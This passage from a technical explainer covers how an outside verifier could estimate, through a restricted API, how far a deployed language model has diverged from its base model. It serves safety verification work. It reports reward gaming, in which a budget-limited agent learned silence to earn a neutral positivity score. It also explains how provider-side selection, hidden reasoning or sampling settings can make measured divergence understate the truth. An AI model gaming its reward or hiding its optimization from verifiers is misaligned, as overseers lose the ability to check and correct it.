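# Measuring How Far a Deployed Language Model Has Moved from Its Base Model Through a Restricted API

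## What divergence from a base model is, and what an API shows of it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. Developers usually start by training the model to predict a very large body of text, which yields a pretrained model. They then fine-tune it on chosen examples or with a reward signal, place standing instructions (a system prompt) ahead of the user's question, set the sampling rules, and sometimes generate several answers and show only one. The deployed model is the system that users query, with all of these additions. The base model is the reference for measuring how far the deployed model has moved, and it is usually the pretrained model.

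Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses as a single number how far a deployed model has moved from its base model. AI safety researchers are interested in it because it also roughly measures how hard a developer has pushed the system towards some goal. A developer could promise to keep the divergence under a stated limit, called an optimization budget. A verifier, an outside party that wants to check the promise, seldom has a copy of either model. Instead, it has access to an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts text over the network and returns text, perhaps with a few numbers attached.

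### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities for all the tokens at one position make up the next-token distribution.

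Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the deployed model gives them logits of 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The exponentials are about 1, 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 8, so the probabilities are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. After the same text, the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Fine-tuning has made C and D, the base model's least likely tokens, the most likely.

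| Token | Base q | Deployed p | Ratio p/q | log2 of the ratio | p times that log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.125 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

APIs that return probabilities return them as logarithms. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and smaller probabilities have negative log-probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains. Base-2 logarithms give values in bits and natural logarithms give values in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

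### KL divergence and the sum over tokens

The KL divergence of the deployed model p from the base model q is the average, over the outputs of the deployed model, of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) · log2( p(y) / q(y) )

In the four-token example, the last column of the table adds up to 0.875 bits. Some terms are negative because the deployed model gives A and B less probability than the base model does, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the two models matters, although with these numbers KL(q || p) also happens to be 0.875 bits. If the deployed model gave A zero probability, KL(q || p) would be infinite while KL(p || q) stayed finite.

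Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who knows both distributions and must judge which model is writing. When the deployed model is writing, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence the observer can expect to gather for that conclusion. Four bits correspond to odds of about 16 to 1.

Decoding settings are part of the deployed model, and they can move it further from the base model than training did. If the provider always takes the most likely token, the fine-tuned distribution above becomes one that always produces D, and its divergence from the base is log2(1/0.125), or 3 bits. The same setting applied to the base model would make it always produce A, a divergence of 1 bit from its original distribution.

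Real outputs run to hundreds of tokens, and the same definition applies, with y standing for a whole answer. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) give the formal version in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. A language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens, and the probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities, including the probability of stopping. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence between two models over whole answers is a sum over positions, by the chain rule. The term for each position is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over the openings that the deployed model writes. If the four-token choice came up at ten successive positions, with the same two distributions whatever came before, the answers would diverge by 8.75 bits. A divergence of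 only 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a thousand-token answer.

The exact sum can't be computed for neural models because the set of possible strings is infinite, so practitioners estimate it by averaging log ratios over sampled answers. Each prompt has its own KL divergence, and practitioners usually report the average over a chosen set of prompts, which can hide large divergences on a few of them. For example, a system that matches its base model on 99 of 100 prompts and diverges by 400 bits on the last has an average divergence of 4 bits. Cohen and colleagues instead use the worst case over everything the system might observe in their theory. A budget in bits therefore means little unless the developer also states the prompts, the output length and the kind of average.

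### Divergence as a budget for optimization

The idea of limiting optimization through a base distribution goes back to Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She worried that an agent maximizing an imperfect measure of what its operators want would tend to find strange actions that score well but do harm, because the measure left something out. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best few per cent of a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a simple example: a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple is very likely fine, but a search that optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples.

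Suppose a developer draws many answers from the base model, ranks them, and publishes a random one from the best sixteenth. Every answer in that sixteenth becomes 16 times as likely as before, and every other answer becomes impossible. The log ratio is log2(16) for every answer that can still occur, so the KL divergence is exactly 4 bits. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that, in general, restricting a distribution to a set produces a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. A divergence of 4 bits therefore corresponds to the amount of selection needed to keep one answer in sixteen.

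A more common procedure, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-16 diverges less from the base model than sampling only from the top sixteenth of its answers, because the best of sixteen draws sometimes falls outside the top sixteenth. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, a formula that earlier work had treated as the exact value. For n = 16, this bound is 2.65 bits. The true divergence can be much lower when the base model has few distinct answers. If a model says only "0" or "1", each half the time, selection can never produce a divergence above 1 bit, although the formula grows without limit as n increases. The number of samples a developer draws is therefore evidence about the divergence but no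 substitute for measuring it.

Developers also use KL divergence in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a learned reward model scores the answers, and developers commonly subtract from that score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who used KL divergence to measure how much optimization had taken place. As the divergence grew, performance on the true objective rose and then fell, while training continued to optimize the proxy score.

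Other measures of difference make worse budgets than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent under a cap on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward. This is the behaviour the cap was meant to restrain. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the base model stays impossible.

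### The average and the maximum

Taylor's safety guarantee rests on the maximum probability ratio, not on KL divergence. This ratio is the largest factor by which the deployed model raises the probability of any output. If no action becomes more than 16 times as likely, and no action has negative harm, the expected harm can rise at most sixteenfold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the bound for other fractions. Choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. The post *when to use quantilization* explains why a weaker limit is not enough. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base did, all the hidden harm could lie on that action.

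Both measures are Rényi divergences, a family reviewed by van Erven and Harremoës. Each member has a parameter called the order, which is 1 for KL divergence and infinity for the logarithm of the maximum ratio. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so KL divergence never exceeds the log of the maximum ratio. Both equal 4 bits for the quantilizer. In the four-token example, KL divergence is 0.875 bits and the log of the maximum ratio is 2 bits, since the largest ratio is 4, for token D.

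The gap is very large for rare events. Suppose the base model produces an output, or a class of outputs, once in a million times. Under a maximum ratio of 16, the deployed model can produce it at most 16 times in a million. Under a KL cap of 4 bits, it can produce it about 24% of the time. This follows if we sort all outputs into two classes, the event and everything else. Merging outputs cannot increase a divergence (van Erven and Harremoës call this data processing), so the divergence between the two-class distributions is at most 4 bits. If P is the new probability of the event and e the old one, that divergence is at least P · log2(1/e) − 1 bits. Since log2(1/e) is close to 20, P can be at most about 25%, and the exact two-class calculation gives 24%. A model can reach this limit by producing the event 24% of the time and otherwise behaving as the base model does.

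Smaller increases in an output's probability add almost no KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the KL divergence from raising one output from a tiny probability q to a still small probability α as α · log(α/q). Raising a one-in-a-million output to one in a hundred adds about 0.13 bits, and raising it to one in a thousand adds about 0.01 bits. The paper's main theorem shows that if the error in a reward signal is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with vanishing KL divergence while doing no more real good than the base model. Two open reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light tails, where the theorem does not apply, so the result is more a warning about future rewards than a finding about present ones.

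A cap on the maximum ratio gives a verifier the stronger guarantee, but the worst output may never appear in any sample. The verifier can test a cap on the average by sampling, but that cap permits the rare departures that are most important to exclude in a safety case.

### What a budget does not buy

Taylor and later writers describe limits to even the stronger cap. Its usefulness depends heavily on the choice of base distribution, and MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The chain rule suggests one reason for concern. Ten choices in a row, each at a ratio of 16, allow a combined ratio of 16 to the tenth power, about a trillion. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee holds only when there is a bound on how much good the part of the goal missing from the reward can do. If that part can be arbitrarily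 good or bad, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. They beat agents that maximized the faulty reward on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two.

Cohen and colleagues tested an explicit KL budget on a language model. Their agent played a teacher chatting with a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral, an open-weight model, served as the base and also wrote the student's lines. The budget for the whole 256-token transcript was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others (about 14 and 29 bits). With 20 nats the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The divergence came mainly from a few improbable tokens early on. After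 those, silence was the natural continuation of the transcript and added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untouched base model's to those of the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. Silence was at least as frequent in longer chats under the same total budget, which lowers the divergence per token. These results support stating budgets for the whole output and distrusting small per-token figures.

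A deeper difficulty is that a base model only imitates the people whose text it learned from, so a model close to the base can be far from those people. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, the base model takes it with a small probability, and the deployed model copies the base. The deployed model's KL divergence from the base is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Their main theorem goes further, for an idealized imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule over all computable hypotheses. In any situation that is new but simple to describe, this imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour that the person would never show, so some policy gets near-maximal reward at a small total KL divergence from the imitator. More training data barely helps. No real language model is that imitator, and the example confirms only part of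 the argument. The theorem still limits what compliance with a divergence budget could prove, because a deployed model can stay close to its base without the base being safe.

### What the API returns

A verifier who had both models' next-token distributions at every position could compute the divergence directly, but APIs return much less. In its 2023 notebook, OpenAI describes a parameter that returns the log-probability of each token the model produced, and another that also returns up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. One example asks gpt-4o-mini to classify a headline about a tennis champion who joins a symphony orchestra. The response gives "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. It covers only those two tokens at that position, so it does not show how the remaining 1.4% is distributed over the rest of the vocabulary.

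The table below lists the kinds of access from most to least, with what each reveals about the deployed model in the four-token example. Top-k log-probabilities cover only the k most likely tokens, and here k = 2. Logit bias is a parameter that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens.

| Access | What the verifier obtains | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All four probabilities, after any text | Prompts, filters and selection that the provider adds around the model |
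| Scoring access | The probability of any text submitted, such as 0.5 for D or 0.125 for A | Texts that the verifier does not think to submit |
| Top-k log-probabilities with logit bias | D at 0.5 and C at 0.25; a bias can push A or B into the list | Little in principle, at the price of many queries |
| Top-k log-probabilities without logit bias | D at 0.5 and C at 0.25 | How A and B share the remaining 0.25 |
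| Log-probability of the sampled token only | One token per draw with its probability, say D at 0.5 | Every token that the draw did not produce |
| Text with prefix-conditional sampling | Repeated draws after an opening that the verifier has written | The probabilities, which the verifier must infer from counts |
| Text only | Whole answers | The probabilities, and repeated draws at a chosen position |
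| Text with hidden reasoning | The final answer | Some or all of the tokens the model generated first |
| Nothing | No output | Everything |

The levels can combine. For instance, an API might accept a partial answer and also return log-probabilities. Prefix-conditional sampling adds more to text-only access than it seems to. A verifier who can write the opening of an answer can sample the next token a thousand times and count how often D appears. Without that option, the verifier can revisit a position deep in an answer only when the model happens to write the same opening again, which almost never occurs in a long text.

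Some models generate hidden reasoning, tokens that come before the answer and that the API does not return in full. The probability of a visible answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and no single set of next-token probabilities contains that sum. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between visible answers is at most the divergence between full outputs, reasoning included. The measured divergence between visible answers could therefore be low even if the hidden reasoning had changed a lot.

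KL divergence compares two models, but every row of the table describes access to only one. Suppose the verifier learns the example's deployed distribution exactly: 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. If the base model has the same distribution, the divergence is zero. If it has the distribution in the first table, the divergence is 0.875 bits. If it gives D a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly, the divergence is about 4 bits. Nothing in the deployed model's output distinguishes these three cases, and developers often do not offer the base model. An open model that resembles the base is a poor substitute because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The deployed model can be far from the base even if it is close to the substitute and the substitute is close to the base.

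## Estimating divergence when the API returns probabilities

If the API returns log-probabilities, a verifier can estimate the KL divergence by averaging log ratios over sampled answers. But the log ratios vary widely between answers, and the returned probabilities may not be those of the system that wrote the answers.

### Sampling from one model and scoring under both

The simplest method is the plain Monte Carlo estimator. The verifier sends a prompt to the deployed model and collects n answers. For each answer it adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens under the deployed model, does the same under the base model, and subtracts the base total from the deployed total. The average of the n differences is the estimate:

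estimate = (1/n) Σ [ log p(yᵢ) − log q(yᵢ) ]

Teams that fine-tune models already compute this divergence during training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the few lines of code for it and notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

The verifier needs only the log-probability of each token that the deployed model samples. It also needs scoring access to the base model, because the base has to assign a probability to text that the deployed model wrote. To estimate the reverse divergence, KL(q || p), the verifier would instead sample from the base model and need scoring access to the deployed model.

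The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions equals the true divergence. Samples come from the deployed model, so on average each log ratio is weighted by its answer's probability under that model, as in the definition. A single sample can still be far off. In the four-token example, one draw gives 2 bits half the time, 1 bit a quarter of the time, and −1 or −2 bits the rest of the time, even though KL divergence is never negative. These values average to the true 0.875 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.45 bits.

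Large negative values are very unlikely, though. The ratio q(y)/p(y) averages to at most 1 over the deployed model's outputs, so the average log ratio of n independent answers falls below −c nats with probability at most e^(−nc). For 100 answers, the probability of an average below −0.1 nats is less than 1 in 20,000. A verifier who gets such a result should check the set-up for mistakes before attributing it to chance.

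### Adding a control variate

A control variate is a second quantity, computed from the same samples, whose true average the verifier already knows. If it tends to be high when the main quantity is low, adding it cancels some of the noise and leaves the average unchanged. The usual choice here is q(y)/p(y) − 1, whose true average is zero. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed adding it with a weight of 1, so that each answer contributes

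log( p(y) / q(y) ) + q(y)/p(y) − 1

with the logarithm in nats. This expression can't be negative, because log x never exceeds x − 1. In the four-token example the true divergence is 0.61 nats, and the control variate cuts the standard deviation of one draw from 1.01 nats to 0.43.

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, one plain sample had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, and the control variate reduced this to 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats, it fell only from 2 times to 1.7 times. He also described a shortcut, half the squared log ratio, which is less noisy than the plain estimator but biased, by 0.2% at the smaller divergence and 25% at the larger one. The shortcut doesn't work for whole answers that diverge by several nats, because its average is at least half the square of the true divergence. If the true value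 were 7 nats, it would give at least 24.5 on average.

Many training libraries use the control variate, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes it as generally reducing variance. Amini and colleagues tested it on language models and found a case where the estimate is much worse with it than without it. Their base model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. They trained it further to write positive reviews using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They then used the first two to eight tokens of each of 512 reviews as a prompt and drew 4,000 continuations per prompt from the new model. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation, in nats, for different numbers of samples.

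| Estimator | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, fitted weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

These standard deviations appear to be for averages over all 512 prompts. If so, the standard deviation for a single response is about 23 times as large (the square root of 512), or roughly 3.6 nats under plain Monte Carlo.

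With a weight of 1, the control variate multiplied the standard deviation by about 16. The increase comes from texts that the base model often writes and the deployed model almost never does, which here were negative reviews. Suppose the base model gives a text a probability of 0.1 and the deployed model gives it one in a million. A verifier with 4,000 samples will probably never draw that text, and the estimate is then about 0.1 nats too low. If the verifier draws it once, its ratio of 100,000 raises the estimate by 25 nats. Amini and colleagues found the instability mainly on neutral and negative prompts, where such texts are more common. They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Failing to draw such texts would also lower the estimate, by at most 1 nat, since the ratio can't fall below zero.

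Fitting the weight to a pilot sample of 1,000 answers removed the damage, but also any visible benefit. A verifier therefore has little reason to use this control variate when comparing whole answers after substantial fine-tuning. It is better suited to checking whether two nearly identical models differ.

### Computing the exact divergence at each position

The method in the last row of the table removes some of the randomness in plain Monte Carlo, which samples both the opening of an answer and the token that follows it. A verifier who has both models' next-token distributions after that opening can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of relying on the sampled token. Amini and colleagues do this at every position of every sampled answer and add up the results. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given some known information.

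In the four-token example, the method gives exactly 0.875 bits from a single draw. In the ten-position version, one sampled answer gives exactly 8.75 bits, while the plain estimate has a standard deviation of 4.6 bits. In real text, the divergence at each position depends on the tokens before it, so some noise remains. The estimate can never be negative, because it is a sum of KL divergences, which are never negative.

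The calculation requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position, from both models. This is a severe requirement for a verifier who can only use an API, but someone who runs both models can meet it with little extra computation, because a model already produces the full distribution when it picks a token.

Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that their estimator never has more variance than plain Monte Carlo. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is false in general. A quantilizer illustrates why. Suppose the base model writes the one-token answer X one time in eight. Otherwise it writes Y, which it follows with Z one time in seven. The answers X and YZ then each have probability one eighth. A deployed model restricted to those two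 answers writes each half the time.

Every answer the deployed model writes is four times as likely as it was under the base model, so plain Monte Carlo gives exactly 2 bits from any single sample. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate adds 0.60 bits for the first position to the later divergence, which is 0 bits after X and 2.81 bits after Y. The total is either 0.60 or 3.40 bits, which is correct on average but wrong on every sample. In plain Monte Carlo, the variation from the first token exactly cancels the variation in the later divergence, and averaging over the first token removes this cancellation.

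In practice, Rao-Blackwellization usually reduces the variance. Re and colleagues compared the two estimators on several pairs of open models, with answers of up to 256 tokens. The ratio of Rao-Blackwellized to plain variance was 0.86 for the GPT-2 review model and, for two more recent open models, 0.77 for Tülu 3 and 0.32 for Gemma 2. Between consecutive rounds of preference training on Gemma, where the two models were very close, the ratio fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. The plain estimator would need 9 to 17 times as many samples to reach the same variance. The plain estimator had the lower variance on 1.5% of all prompts and 12.3% of the Tülu prompts. Blending the two estimators with a fitted weight recovered most of the loss, lowering the median variance ratio on those prompts from 1.13 to 0.97. The method helps most when the divergence budget is small, meaning the deployed model is supposed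 to stay near its base.

### What a top-k list leaves open

Production APIs that return alternative tokens return only the most likely few. Suppose the verifier knows the base model completely and obtains the deployed model's top-k log-probabilities at some position. The listed tokens contribute a known amount, H, to the divergence at that position. The rest depends on how the deployed model distributes t, the total probability of the unlisted tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that properly normalized log-probabilities determine t exactly, because all probabilities sum to 1, and that no unlisted token can be more likely than the last token on the list. These two facts limit the possible distributions of t.

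The divergence is smallest when the deployed model shares out the unseen mass in the same proportions as the base. It is largest when the deployed model piles the mass onto the tokens that the base considers least likely. Let s be the base model's total probability for the unseen tokens, m its probability for the least likely of them, and c the deployed probability of the last listed token. Then

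H + t · log2( t / s ) ≤ KL at this position ≤ H + t · log2( min(t, c) / m )

In the four-token example with k = 2, the API returns D at 0.5 and C at 0.25, which contribute 1.25 bits and leave an unseen mass of 0.25. The base model gives the unseen tokens A and B a total of 0.75, so the lower bound is 1.25 + 0.25 · log2(0.25/0.75), or 0.854 bits. The upper bound puts all the unseen mass on B, which contributes 0 bits because the base model also gives B 0.25, so the bound is 1.25 bits. The true value is 0.875 bits, close to the lower bound. With k = 1, the unseen mass doubles to 0.5 and the range widens to 0.596–2 bits. With k = 3, only one token is missing, so the verifier can find its probability by subtraction and calculate the divergence exactly.

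The bounds are much further apart for a real vocabulary, because a base model gives many tokens probabilities of one in a billion or lower. The next table assumes that m is 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) for enough tokens to hold the unseen mass, that c is 0.001, and that the base model gives the unseen tokens the same total probability as the deployed model. The gap between the bounds is then about 20 bits times the unseen mass.

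| Unseen mass at each position | Gap per token | Gap over a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.2 bits | 100 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.02 bits | 10 bits |

Raising k helps only by shrinking the unseen mass, and how quickly that mass shrinks depends on the model and the text. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that the covered mass rises quickly with k and that the 16 most likely tokens held most of the mass. Nie and colleagues measured 3,200 positions in a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, that they had trained on school mathematics. The top 20 tokens left an average of 0.176 of the mass uncovered, which would put the gap at about 3.5 bits per token under the table's assumptions. If an API returned only relative scores, the verifier could not compute the unseen mass, and the distribution at each position would be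 far less certain. Nie and colleagues measure this ambiguity as the largest total variation distance between two distributions that both fit the returned list. At k = 20, it rises from 0.176 when the API returns probabilities to 0.908 when it returns only relative scores.

By the chain rule, averaging the lower bound at each position over sampled answers and adding the results across positions gives a lower bound on the total divergence. A verifier can use this to show that a developer has exceeded a divergence budget, but the upper bound is usually too loose to show that a developer has stayed within one.

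An extra assumption about the unseen tokens can tighten the bound. Training software that stores only the top few probabilities has the same gap, and *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes two ways to fill it. One treats all unseen tokens as a single token, which gives the lower bound above. The other spreads the unseen probability evenly among them, which happens to be exactly right in the four-token example. Either choice is reasonable for comparing neighbouring versions of a model during training, but harder to justify when a developer has a reason to hide something among the unseen tokens.

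Nie and colleagues consider a party who, like a verifier, knows the base model and assumes that fine-tuning raised no unseen token's logit by more than a fixed margin. They found that the assumption fails after aggressive fine-tuning, and that nobody can test it on unseen tokens without the full logits. Using it to check a budget is also nearly circular, because a limit on how much any token's logit can rise is close to what the verifier is trying to establish.

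Sampling is a better way to account for the tokens missing from the list. At each position the verifier takes H, the exact contribution of the listed tokens, and adds the log ratio of the sampled token only if that token is unlisted. The estimate is unbiased because unlisted tokens are sampled at their true rates. In the four-token example with k = 2, this method lowers the standard deviation of one draw from 1.45 to 0.70 bits. It requires the API to return the log-probability of the sampled token even when that token is unlisted, and it may still miss unlisted tokens that are very rare but much more likely than under the base model. Where an API offers logit bias, the verifier can recover the probabilities of the unlisted tokens.

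### When the returned probabilities belong to a different system

All these estimators assume that the API's log-probabilities describe the distribution that produced the text. This assumption often fails because an API may compute log-probabilities before it applies decoding settings such as temperature and top-p. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T, so values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

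If the text comes from a distribution p′ while the API reports p, the average log ratio is too low by exactly KL(p′ || p). In the four-token example at a temperature of 0.5, the deployed system diverges from the base by 1.68 bits, but the verifier's estimate settles at 1.5. With top-p at 0.75, which keeps only C and D, the true divergence is 2.08 bits and the estimate 1.67. A verifier who knows the settings can correct the top-p error by renormalizing the listed probabilities, provided that the list covers every token kept. (Truncating the base model in the same way is no remedy, since the divergence then becomes infinite as soon as the deployed model uses a token the base has lost.)

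The same formula applies to anything the provider does after computing the probabilities, and selection is the worst case. Suppose a provider serves the base model itself, draws 16 answers to each question and shows the best. The log-probabilities don't reflect the discarded answers, so every answer has the same log-probability under both models and the estimate is exactly zero, however many answers the verifier collects. The true divergence may be as high as 2.65 bits.

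Hidden reasoning causes the opposite error. The API's log-probabilities for the visible answer depend on the particular reasoning preceding it, which the verifier can't read. If the base model scores the answer without that reasoning, the average log ratio overestimates the divergence between visible answers.

The divergence depends on what text the verifier puts before the answer when scoring it under the base model. Chat systems wrap each message in special markers and often place a system prompt before it, and a pretrained model may never have seen those markers in training. If the verifier uses a bare question instead, the base might continue with more questions, and the estimate then includes the divergence from starting to answer at all. A transcript with the speakers' names gives a different base distribution and a different divergence. The marker that ends a turn can also inflate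 the estimate. If the base gives it a log-probability of −20 nats, it adds nearly 20 nats to every completed answer, whatever its content. The verifier can avoid this by comparing the marker with the base model's own end-of-text token, or by leaving it out.

Researchers often avoid the formatting problem by choosing a later reference model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats KL divergence as an optimization budget, but measures it from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This leaves out whatever the supervised stage changed, and the verifier can't recover that part by adding a second measurement because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

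Different tokenizers are less of a problem for plain Monte Carlo than for the other methods. If the base model splits a word into two tokens and the deployed model treats it as one, each model still assigns a total log-probability to the same text. Small errors remain because several token sequences can spell the same text and the verifier usually scores only one of them. Methods that compare next-token distributions position by position no longer have a common vocabulary.

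If an API rounds log-probabilities to two decimals, each is off by at most 0.005 nats. Over 500 tokens, the total error could reach 2.5 nats, but it is typically about 0.06 if the errors are independent. Placeholder values are a bigger problem than rounding. If a provider replaces very low log-probabilities with a fixed number, it distorts the ratios for the tokens where they are most extreme, and leaving those tokens out also biases the estimate.

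The same prompt can also get slightly different logits on different runs, because computers round each addition and the order of the additions can depend on what else the hardware is processing. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats in each logit makes a run diverge from the noiseless model by up to about 0.00125 nats per token, or 0.6 nats over 500 tokens. A verifier cannot check a divergence budget smaller than this through such an API. A verifier who can run the base model on the same service can measure this noise floor by estimating the base model's divergence from itself.

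### How many responses a verifier needs

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If the log ratio of one response has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n responses has a standard error of σ/√n, and about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a margin of error of d, the verifier therefore needs

n = ( 1.96 · σ / d )²

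If the standard deviation is 20 nats per response, a margin of 1 nat requires n = 39.2², or about 1,540 responses. Halving the margin quadruples n. A standard deviation of 20 nats is plausible for a long answer, since the four-token example has a standard deviation of 1.01 nats per token, which comes to about 20 over 400 independent positions. The GPT-2 reviews have a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 nats, so a margin of 1 nat would require only about 50 responses to one prompt.

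The number of responses needed falls in proportion to the variance. At the variance ratio of 0.32 that Re and colleagues found for Gemma 2, about 490 responses are needed instead of 1,540. At 0.06, for two nearly identical versions, fewer than 100 are needed. At 0.86, for the GPT-2 pair, the saving is about 200 responses. Whether full next-token distributions are worth having therefore depends on how close the models are.

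The verifier has to estimate σ from a pilot sample. If the budget refers to an average over prompts, σ must include the differences between prompts, and 1,540 responses to one prompt give no information about the others. The rule also relies on the sample containing the outputs that matter. If a forbidden output occurs once in a million answers under the base model and never in 1,540 answers from the deployed model, the deployed rate could still be as high as about 0.2% at 95% confidence, nearly 2,000 times the base rate.

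Scoring access to the deployed model helps a verifier estimate how often the model produces a rare output that the verifier can specify. The verifier scores the phrase after every prefix of a set of sampled texts and adds up the probabilities, instead of counting how often the model writes it. Re and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 7,647 phrases of one to six words. From 4,000 samples, their estimator reached a relative error of 20% or less for 79.7% of the phrases, against 11.4% for counting. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared even in 4 million samples, but their estimator still produced an estimate. Scoring takes extra computation, but for half of the phrases they could estimate reliably enough to compare, their method needed at most 1.3% of the computation that counting would have needed. A verifier could run the same procedure on the base model and divide one rate by the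 other to get the probability ratio for that phrase.

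## What can be learned from sampled text alone

If an API returns text without log-probabilities, the verifier can't compute log ratios, because the deployed model's probability for each answer is unknown. The verifier can still collect answers from the deployed model and score them under the base model if the base model has open weights or its developer offers scoring access.

### The cross-entropy bound

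The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(p || q) = [ − Σ p(y) · log2 q(y) ] − [ − Σ p(y) · log2 p(y) ]

The first bracket is the cross-entropy, the average surprise, in bits, of the deployed model's outputs under the base model. The second is the deployed model's own entropy, or how unpredictable its outputs are. In the four-token example, the cross-entropy is 2.625 bits and the entropy is 1.75 bits, so the true divergence is the difference, 0.875 bits. The verifier can estimate the cross-entropy from text alone by averaging the surprise of each sampled token under the base model, which is 1 bit for A, 2 for B and 3 for C or D.

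Entropy is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the KL divergence. This holds for the true average, but a sampled average can fall below the true one by chance. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that this sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of answers, even when the cross-entropy is large. If no answer has a surprise above F nats under the base model, the sampled average lies within F · √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With F at 2,000 nats, 1,000 answers and δ at 5%, the worst-case margin is 86 nats. A pilot sample usually justifies a much smaller margin.

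The sampling error matters less than the missing entropy. If the four-token choice were repeated 500 times, the cross-entropy would be 1,312.5 bits and the true divergence 437.5 bits. The bound is even less useful when the two models are close. Suppose a developer deploys the base model unchanged and its answers have 1 bit of entropy per token. The true divergence is zero, but the bound for a 500-token answer is 500 bits, so the developer could not use it to show compliance with a budget of 10 bits.

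The bound is tight only when the deployed model's answers are almost completely predictable. If the provider always takes the most likely token, the entropy is zero, and scoring a single answer under the base model gives the exact divergence for that prompt. This is why the divergence was exactly 3 bits when the model always produced D.

### How much entropy whole answers can prove

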